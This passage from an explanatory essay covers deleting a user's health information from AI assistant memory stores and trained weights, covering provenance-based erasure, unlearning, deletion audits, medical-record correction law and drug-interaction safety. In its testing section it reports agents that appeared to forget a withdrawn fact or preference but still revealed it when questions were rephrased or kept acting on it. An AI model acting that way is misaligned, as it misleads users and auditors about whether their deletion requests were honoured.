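Linera protects against someone who steals the files after the deletion, but not against someone who already copied the master secret. An operator that includes the master secret in its nightly backups would lose this protection. The secret is small enough to keep in a hardware security module, a tamper-resistant device. An attacker could still see that Maria had deleted something and how many memories had come from it, because Linera does not encrypt the links between items.

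### How much one deletion destroys

A memory written from *f* messages becomes unreadable if Maria forgets any one of them. If she forgets a random share *p* of all her messages, each message survives with probability 1 − *p*, and the memory survives with probability of about

(1 − *p*)*ᶠ*

For *p* = 1%, a memory written from four messages survives with probability 0.99⁴, or 96.1%, so Maria loses about 3.9% of such memories. For a memory written from 100 messages the probability is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or 36.6%, and she loses about 63.4%. Ameur and colleagues call this loss the *forgetting radius*. They measured it for two ways of writing memories:

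| How the model wrote memories | Average number of messages behind each | Predicted loss at 1% | Measured loss at 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facts from four messages at a time | 3.8 | 3.8% | 3.8% |
| Summaries of whole sessions, using earlier summaries | 181.5 | 77.2% | 73.0% |

Putting 181.5 into the formula would give a loss of 84%. The prediction is lower because the researchers applied the formula to each memory separately. Some memories depended on far fewer messages than average, so they were more likely to survive.

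Maria wants to forget one fact, not a random 1% of her messages. In a smaller run with five conversations, forgetting a single message erased an average of 58 derived memories and at most 234. Her message about sertraline would probably be near the top of that range, because the software retrieves it whenever she asks about medicines. The program mem0 gives its model the last ten messages each time it writes a memory. When the researchers added Linera to mem0 and forgot the messages with planted secrets, only 3 of 130 memories remained.

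The model can recover most of the lost accuracy by rewriting the affected memories from the surviving messages. The researchers scored the assistant's answers out of 100 for how closely they matched the correct ones. When each memory summarized a session, forgetting 1% of messages cut the score from 27.8 to 13.8. Rewriting the summaries of 169 sessions brought it back to 27.9 and took 19 minutes on one graphics processor. When each memory covered four messages, the score started higher, at 31.8, and fell only to 30.7. Rewriting 57 short passages brought it back to 31.8.

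Writing memories from a few messages at a time therefore looks better on both counts, at least with the seven-billion-parameter model used here. A stronger model might make better use of a whole session. For example, it could link a complaint in March to one in May about the same knee, which a model that is given four messages at a time can't do.

### What survives in other places

Linera erases a message and everything written from it, but Ameur and colleagues point out that no storage method can erase what other messages also reveal. The pharmacy and therapy messages that Maria wrote herself have their own keys and remain readable. Rewriting could even bring the diagnosis back if a model summarized her surviving messages about a therapist and slow-acting tablets as "probably takes an antidepressant". Linera would treat this summary as a new memory with legitimate sources.

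Models are good at reconstructing a deleted fact from related records. In *AfterDeleteBench*, Saleh, Nahavandi and colleagues (2026) split invented codes into three parts, kept each part in a separate record, and gave the models the rule for joining them. Although the complete code no longer appeared anywhere, three models rebuilt it exactly in 62–99% of cases. *Auditing Forgetting in Limited Memory Language Models* (2026) examined models that look facts up in a database instead of learning them in training. When a fact was deleted, almost all of the correct answers the models still gave came from related entries in the database, and almost none came from the models' weights.

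An operator can try to stop a deleted fact from being saved again, for instance when the hospital next syncs its records. Saleh and colleagues tested a filter that keeps a coded fingerprint of the deleted text and rejects any new memory that matches it. The operator doesn't have to keep the text itself, but the match must be exact, so a filter for "sertraline" would let the brand name "Zoloft" through.

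Copies that have left the system are also out of reach. The operator can't recall the email to Maria's manager or the file on her laptop. It can ask a connected service to delete its copy, as the law often requires, but a reply is weak evidence of deletion. Xu, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Machine Unlearning for Large Language Models*, a survey of research up to August 2026, warn that an acknowledgment may show only that the other party received the request. They also note that a copy on a disconnected device can restore the data when it reconnects, as Maria's old tablet could if it still held her chats.

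### Removing a fact from trained weights

If the operator trained a model on Maria's chats, it would need machine unlearning to remove any traces of her diagnosis from the weights. The ideal result is a model that behaves as if its developer had trained it from scratch without her data. Retraining would achieve this, but it is often infeasible, and no operator could do it for every request. Researchers have developed cheaper approximations:

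- *Gradient ascent* reverses ordinary training for the unwanted text, so that the model becomes worse at predicting it. This can damage the model's general use of language, and later versions ease off as the text becomes less likely.
- *Representation methods* change the weights so that the unwanted text produces meaningless activity inside the model, while ordinary text produces the same activity as before.
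- *Controls on the prompt or output* tell the model not to reveal something, or block the answer. They leave the weights unchanged.

Xu and colleagues found that passing one test is weak evidence that a model has forgotten a fact. Facts that seemed gone have come back when researchers rephrased the question, sampled many answers, trained the model a little further or rounded its weights to save memory. Comparing the model before and after unlearning can also reveal what the developer removed. The ranking of methods depends on the test too. In one comparison, a method led because it strongly suppressed the unwanted text, but it lost that lead when the researchers also scored privacy.

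Few unlearning methods have formal guarantees. *Forgetting-MarI* describes current techniques as largely rules of thumb. Its own method has a provable limit on what remains, and was tested on models of up to eight billion parameters. *Why Forget-Only Unlearning Needs Memorization*, by Radić, Singhal and Sanyal, proves that unlearning isn't possible in general for someone who has only the trained model and the data to forget. The developer also needs the rest of the training data or extra information saved during training. To unlearn Maria's message, the operator would therefore need to have kept both the message and records about everyone else's data.

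Removing a fact from only the weights or only the memory store may not last, because the other can supply it again. *Agentic Unlearning* (2026) therefore removes it from both together. In a test on medical questions, summarized by Xu and colleagues, searches of the memory store returned no deleted items. The model still answered 73.0% of the questions it was meant to forget, compared with 92.5% of other questions. It may have learned many of those answers from general medical texts, so the test doesn't show how well the method would remove a private fact about one person.

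At present, an operator can't credibly promise to remove one user's diagnosis from a large model trained on it. Keeping health chats out of training is much easier.

### Checking that a deletion worked

Maria can ask the assistant in a new chat what it knows about her health, or read an export of her data, but either check can miss information that remains.

The operator could give Maria a deletion receipt. Ameur and colleagues describe ForgetAgent, a system by Singhal that deletes data from the several layers of an agent's memory and issues such receipts. To help her, a receipt would list each place the operator searched, the number of derived memories it deleted, the date the last backup will expire and the places it did not check. It shouldn't repeat the diagnosis. A receipt helps in a dispute because it commits the operator to a specific claim, but a dishonest or careless company could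 issue one and keep the data.

With Linera, an outside auditor can use the stored files and the current master secret to confirm that the forgotten items no longer decrypt, but can't confirm that nobody copied the earlier master secret. A hardware device that never releases the secret would reduce that doubt.

An audit of the files should also include places an ordinary search ignores, such as deleted database rows, history tables and backups. Xu and colleagues propose reporting the share of places tested separately from the share that passed. Suppose Maria's diagnosis could be in nine places, and the auditor tests seven and finds six clean. The operator might advertise a pass rate of six in seven, or 86%. Under the survey's rule, it would have to report that it tested 78% of the nine places and that 67% of the nine passed. Both figures would still be accurate only if the list of places is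 complete.

A recovery test asks whether anyone can still get the fact out. Saleh and colleagues designed one around a comparison:

1. They create two identical agents and tell only one of them an invented secret.
2. They let both agents write summaries, then delete the secret message from the agent that received it and a neutral message from the other.
3. They ask both agents for the secret.

In the main test, a single question recovered about two-thirds of the deleted secrets, while agents that had never received them revealed none. When the software also removed every summary that its provenance record linked to the deleted message, recovery fell to zero. The researchers had a complete provenance record, which an operator may not have.

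The comparison with people who never mentioned the fact matters more for a diagnosis than for a code, because a model may guess a common condition such as depression from a few remarks about bad sleep. If it named depression for 30% of people who had deleted the diagnosis and 28% of similar people who had never mentioned it, little of the diagnosis would remain after deletion. Without the second group, the 30% would look like a serious failure to delete it.

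Tests can also mislead in the operator's favor by missing information that the system still holds. Saleh and colleagues found that their scoring software sometimes missed a secret that the model had revealed in an unexpected format. Yao and colleagues found that an agent that had only been told to forget a fact could pass one question, but always revealed the fact when they asked in six different ways. After they deleted a preference that the user had withdrawn from another agent's source text, that agent never mentioned the preference but still acted on it in 80% of runs. The equivalent for Maria would be an assistant that never mentions depression but keeps steering her away from alcohol and late nights.

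Testing whether a fact has been deleted can undo the deletion. According to *Privacy Protection in Self-Evolving Personal Agents* (2026), the software wrote a recovered secret back into memory in 73.5% of 200 cases from AfterDeleteBench, and revealed it again in a fresh session in 51.0%. An auditor should therefore work on a copy of the memory store and destroy the copy afterwards. The paper also recommends testing the memory, the prompt, the weights and any skills the agent has learned, since a clean result for one does not show that the others are clean.

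The operator also has to define what it means by deletion, or a test won't have a clear result. *LEDGER* sets a demanding standard: the memory must never again return a fact recorded before the user asked to forget it, even when asked about the past. Most operators promise less, so a regulator would first have to ask what they mean by "deleted".

A regulator could test that promise without Maria's records. It could open accounts for invented patients, mention a diagnosis in some of them, use the accounts for a few months and then ask the assistant to forget the diagnosis. Article 58 of the GDPR lets a data protection authority demand access to a company's data and equipment, so the authority could compare the assistant's answers with what remains in the files.

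## Correcting, hiding or deleting: the effect on medical advice

Suppose Maria asks the assistant to forget her depression, and the operator fully complies, erasing her message about the diagnosis, the note about sertraline and the entry "avoids ibuprofen because of medication". She still takes sertraline. When her knee hurts again a month later, she asks which painkiller will get her through a long run, and the assistant suggests ibuprofen.

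The US prescribing information for sertraline warns that the drug raises the risk of bleeding, and that ibuprofen, aspirin and similar painkillers may add to that risk. It also warns that sertraline can cause a dangerous reaction called serotonin syndrome when combined with products such as the painkiller tramadol, some migraine drugs and St John's wort, a herbal remedy that people often buy for low mood. A few days of ibuprofen would not harm most healthy runners, but the danger is greater for older people and anyone who has had a stomach ulcer.

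Erasing the diagnosis may also leave behind a memory that supports the wrong advice. If Maria once wrote that ibuprofen always settles her knee, that message would survive because it has nothing to do with depression. *MemEvoBench* (2026), a benchmark of harm caused by agents' memories, includes among its health risks an agent that recalls a medicine worked before and doesn't check what the person takes now. After the deletion, Maria's assistant would have no record to check against. The more thoroughly an operator erases what the model derived from a fact, the more likely it is that the warning will be lost too.

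### Four requests that sound like "forget"

People use the word "forget" for requests that need different operations.

| Operation | What stays in the memory store | Who can still reach the fact | What Maria might say |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correcting | The new value, and often the old one in an earlier chat | The assistant, for any use she allows | "I take 50 mg, not 100" |
| Marking as past | The fact, with the date it ended | The assistant, as part of her history | "I came off sertraline in March" |
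| Hiding from some uses | Everything | The uses she permits, the operator, and anyone who steals the data or obtains a court order | "Keep this out of my emails" |
| Erasing | Nothing, if every copy and every sufficient set of clues goes | Only people and services that already have a copy | "I don't want you to have this" |

If Maria had recovered and stopped the tablets, marking sertraline as past would stop needless warnings about ibuprofen. The date she stopped would still matter, because some interactions remain possible after the last tablet. The prescribing information requires at least 14 days between stopping sertraline and starting an MAOI, an older type of antidepressant.

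If the email to her manager prompted the request, hiding the diagnosis would solve her problem and keep the medicine check. Hiding it would not help if she feared a data breach, since the operator would still hold it. An assistant that offers only a delete button for all of these requests will often do either more or less than the user wanted.

### The right to correct a record

Maria's right under HIPAA to correct her records applies to the hospital. Under section 164.526 of the Code of Federal Regulations, *Amendment of protected health information* (2020), she can request a change to her designated record set for as long as the hospital keeps it. According to MICA's *Requests for Amending Medical Records*, the hospital has 60 days to act and can take up to 30 more if it explains the delay in writing.

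Suppose the hospital's file says "recurrent depression" although Maria has had only one episode. If the hospital agrees to correct this, the original wording still stays beside the correction under the rule, which Bricker Graydon reproduces. It stays because a later doctor may need to know what an earlier doctor believed when choosing a treatment.

Besides refusing to change an accurate entry, the hospital may refuse if it did not create the entry, unless Maria has reasonable grounds to believe that whoever did can no longer deal with her request. A refusal must give the reason and explain how she can file a statement of disagreement, according to Compliancy Group's *When Can a Covered Entity Deny a Request to Amend PHI?*

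If the hospital accepts the correction, it must also make reasonable efforts to inform anyone Maria names as having received the old information and needing the new. She could name the operator of her consumer assistant, which may have synced the wrong entry. HIPAA gives her no right to correct the operator's own copy. Washington's health data law lets her delete such data but not correct it, while California's general privacy law includes a right to correction.

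In Lisbon, Article 16 of the GDPR requires both the hospital and the operator to correct inaccurate data without undue delay. Maria can also have incomplete data completed, if necessary by adding her own statement. Under Article 18, she can have a controller restrict its use of a disputed fact while it checks whether the fact is accurate. These rights extend to derived memories, including a model's wrong guess that a user is depressed.

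It is harder to decide how to correct a diagnosis that a doctor made in good faith and later abandoned. The ICO's guidance on correction suggests that a medical file should probably show both the first diagnosis and the later finding, so for hospitals the European and American rules often lead to the same result.

Changing the medication list in an assistant doesn't change either hospital's file, because the assistant can edit only its own copy. Other clinicians rely on the hospitals' lists, and it would be risky to let software remove a drug from them because of a remark in a chat. Maria therefore has to tell her doctor as well when she stops sertraline. If the assistant's list and a hospital's list disagree, the assistant should show her both entries with their dates and ask which is right.

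### Patients who hid their records from a clinic

A trial in Indianapolis offers rare evidence of what patients do when they can hide records. In 2013 a primary care clinic let patients choose which doctors, nurses and other staff could see their electronic files. They could hide everything or any of five sensitive categories, including mental health. Schwartz, Caine and colleagues report in *Patient Preferences in Controlling Access to Their Electronic Health Records* that 105 of the 139 patients they approached took part, and 60 of the 105 hid nothing.

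Of the 45 patients who restricted access, 36 hid the entire record from at least one person. Only nine hid part of it, and four singled out mental health. Schwartz and colleagues suspect that the form encouraged this, because a patient could hide everything by ticking one box. A patient who ticked it to keep depression private could also hide a penicillin allergy. An assistant whose simplest control is "delete all health memories" makes the same mistake easy.

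The system also failed to hide some of the data that patients chose to hide. In *Designing a System for Patients Controlling Providers' Access*, Leventhal, Cummins and colleagues describe a demonstration with a fictional patient who had hidden all mental health data. A search for the anti-anxiety drug alprazolam no longer returned the pharmacy records, but it still returned two discharge summaries and a visit note that mentioned the drug. The researchers did not tell patients about this gap because they thought the explanation would be too hard to follow.

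Clinicians could press a button labeled "Break Glass" to see everything. In the following months, 92 of the patients came back to the clinic. Clinicians used the button for six of the 43 who had hidden something and none of the 49 who had not. They mostly respected the patients' choices, although 71% of them expected the quality of care to suffer. The screens gave no sign that anything was missing, so the difference between the groups suggests that some clinicians noticed gaps. The trial was far too small to show whether hidden records harmed anyone.

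Doctors in Sweden, where patients can also block parts of their files, raised the same worry. *Why Do They Need to Check Me?* reports interviews with 12 hospital doctors in 2013. One feared giving wrong or even dangerous care, but accepted that people may decide such things for themselves. Another preferred the system to show that something was hidden, so that the doctor could ask about it. The Indianapolis team had rejected such a sign because a doctor might guess what was behind it.

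A doctor who lacks a fact can still examine the patient, ask questions or override access restrictions on the record in an emergency ("break the glass"). An assistant has only what the user types and what it has stored, and emergency access cannot recover a fact that has been erased.

### People who never disclose the fact

*The Role of Health Care Experience and Consumer Information Efficacy*, a national survey, found that 12.3% of American adults had withheld information from a health care provider because they worried about the privacy and security of their records. *Association between patient-provider communication and withholding information due to privacy concerns* found a similar share, 10.8%, among 7,738 women surveyed between 2011 and 2018. Women who rated communication with their clinicians more highly were less likely to withhold information.

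Both surveys asked about clinicians. In *Data privacy concerns could hold patients back from using AI*, Vaidya (2026) reports on a smaller 2026 survey about AI, which found that people were less willing to use it for health care if it needed their personal data. None of the three surveys measured whether a reliable delete button would make people more open, though it seems likely. If Maria had believed the assistant would never forget that she took sertraline, she might not have mentioned it, and the assistant could not have warned her about ibuprofen.

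Keeping health information from doctors can also be dangerous. *Confidentiality protections versus collaborative care in the treatment of substance use disorders* discusses American rules that kept addiction treatment records apart from other medical files, so patients often had to pass the information between doctors themselves. It cites a study in which 59% of patients taking methadone also had a prescription for a drug that could interact with it harmfully. That figure doesn't prove that secrecy was the cause, since doctors sometimes combine such drugs knowingly. The rules now allow one consent to cover all future sharing for treatment.

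### How well assistants use the safety facts they keep

The case for keeping Maria's sertraline note depends on the assistant using it when she asks about her knee. Tests with invented patients suggest that the assistant often wouldn't use it.

In *MedMemoryBench*, Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026) simulated a year of consultations for each of 20 people with chronic illnesses, planting facts such as allergies early on. They tested one memory system, Letta, on 87 questions where a mistake could be dangerous. It answered 60 correctly, including 8 of the 12 about drugs the patient should not take and 11 of the 14 about medicines sold without a prescription. These results come from one system and five patients, so they are only a rough guide.

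Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *MedGraph*, used the same benchmark to find where such failures begin. They selected 89 questions whose answers depended on a recorded safety fact, and five existing memory systems failed to pass that fact to the model in 38–81% of cases. In one question, much like Maria's, a patient whose knee pain had returned asked about taking a painkiller again. A doctor had stopped the patient's ibuprofen because it can damage the kidneys when combined with two drugs they were taking. One system held the warning but didn't retrieve it, and the model replied that an old painkiller could be considered. With another system, the model accepted a single dose of ibuprofen if the pain was bad.

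MedGraph, the researchers' own system, attaches every safety fact to every question, even when the question doesn't seem to need it, so the needed fact was missing in only 1.1% of cases. Accuracy on questions that depended on such facts was 60.4%, compared with 44.9% for the best of the other systems. The model still got about four in ten of these questions wrong, so supplying the fact is necessary but not enough.

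A drawback of this method is that MedGraph never removes a safety fact. An allergy stays on the list after a doctor has ruled it out, and so does a warning about a drug the patient no longer takes. If a user asked MedGraph to forget sertraline, it would still attach the drug to every future question.

Outdated facts also cause errors. *MedCache* (2026) found that they accounted for the largest share of mistakes in nearly every clinical memory system it tested. When asked for a patient's latest result on a blood-clotting test, three of the systems gave 102.8 seconds instead of the correct 38.6.

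Maria may never say outright that a fact has changed. *STALE* (Chao, Bai and colleagues, 2026) presents 400 scenarios in which a later remark makes an earlier memory invalid without contradicting it. For example, a user who cycles to work mentions a broken leg. The best model tested, Gemini 3.1 Pro, handled 55.2% of the questions correctly. When the new remark concerned the same matter as the old memory, the model recognized the change 92% of the time if asked directly, but objected only 30% of the time if the question assumed the old situation still held. So if Maria mentioned that she had finished tapering off her tablets, and later asked what to avoid "since I'm on sertraline", many models would answer as if she were still taking it.

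These models date from early 2026, and newer ones may do better. Memory design also made a large difference. Chao and colleagues built a prototype that checks old memories whenever new information arrives and marks each one as active or stale. If an old value no longer holds but nothing has replaced it, the prototype marks the current value as unknown. The prototype raised a weak model's score from 8.7% to 68.0%. The "unknown" mark would suit medicines well, because an assistant that doesn't know whether Maria still takes sertraline can ask her.

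None of these benchmarks includes a patient who deletes a medicine and then asks for advice. But they show that Maria loses less protection by deleting than it seems, and that even a person who keeps everything should not rely on the assistant to catch an interaction.

### What to offer when someone deletes a medicine

An operator could warn Maria before it deletes anything that affects medical advice. The message might read: "If you delete this, I can't warn you about painkillers or supplements that interact with sertraline. Do you still take it?" If she has stopped, the assistant can erase the note without asking anything more. If she still takes it, the same screen can offer to hide the note from everything except medicine checks, and make that choice as easy to tap as full deletion. Withdrawing consent is still as easy as the GDPR requires with one such screen, provided that it includes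 a "delete" option. However, Maria reads the warning on the day she deletes the note and may not remember it a year later when she wants a painkiller for her knee.

A second design erases the diagnosis and the drug but keeps a safety flag, such as "check before suggesting ibuprofen". The flag takes effect when it is needed, so Maria doesn't have to remember the risk. But it can go out of date, and without the diagnosis and drug on record, nobody could tell when to remove it. It would need an expiry date or a yearly question to Maria about whether it still applies.

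The flag is itself health data under both the GDPR and Washington's law. When Maria withdraws her consent, the operator can't keep the flag for her own good, because she is able to consent for herself. The operator has to ask her separately whether to keep it, and delete it too if she declines.

Alternatively, the assistant could tell users that its record may be incomplete whenever they ask about medicines. This warning requires no stored data and is true of everyone, including people who have never deleted anything. But users soon stop reading a warning that appears under every answer.

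Maria's hospital, by contrast, must keep the prescription whatever she asks, and its portal assistant can consult it. Erasing the assistant's own note would do little to protect her privacy, so the hospital would do better to let her hide the information, as patients will be able to do under the European Health Data Space.

### Whether a safety flag gives the secret away

The flag can reveal some of what Maria wanted to hide. How much it reveals depends on how many other users have the same flag for other reasons. In an example with invented numbers, 100 of 1,000 users take an antidepressant like sertraline, and 300 others should avoid ibuprofen because of kidney disease, blood thinners, a past ulcer or something else. Someone who sees "check before suggesting ibuprofen" on an account would put the chance that the user takes an antidepressant at 100 in 400, or 25%, compared with 10% for a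 user picked at random.

If the flag also lists tramadol and migraine drugs, and only 20 of the 300 others have reason to avoid all of these, the chance rises to 100 in 120, or 83%. A more useful flag therefore reveals more about her illness. A vague flag protects the secret better but leaves out St John's wort, which may be the product she is most likely to ask about.

One reply is that the flag affects Maria's privacy only if someone else can see it. If she worries about a partner who borrows her phone, the software can use the flag without displaying it, though its replies about painkillers might still hint at it. If she worries about a breach or a court order, the flag would still reveal something, but less than the diagnosis would.

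A better approach is to treat everyone alike. The Indianapolis designers faced the same problem and put the "Break Glass" button on every patient's screen, so that its presence would not reveal whether a patient had hidden anything. When a patient hid a sensitive test, the designers made sure that negative results were hidden as well as positive ones. An assistant can similarly question every user before it recommends a medicine or supplement, as a pharmacist does with a stranger: "Do you take an antidepressant, a blood thinner, blood pressure tablets or any other regular medicine?"

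Maria only needs to answer "yes" to the list as a whole. The assistant can then suggest that she check with a pharmacist, who can ask which drug she takes and doesn't have to tell the operator. Her answer adds little information to the memory store because many people would give the same one, and the software could discard it after replying. The question takes each user a few seconds. It also helps users who never told the assistant about their medicines, or whose notes the search would have missed. For a drug with serious interactions, an operator should ask the question even when the memory store appears complete.
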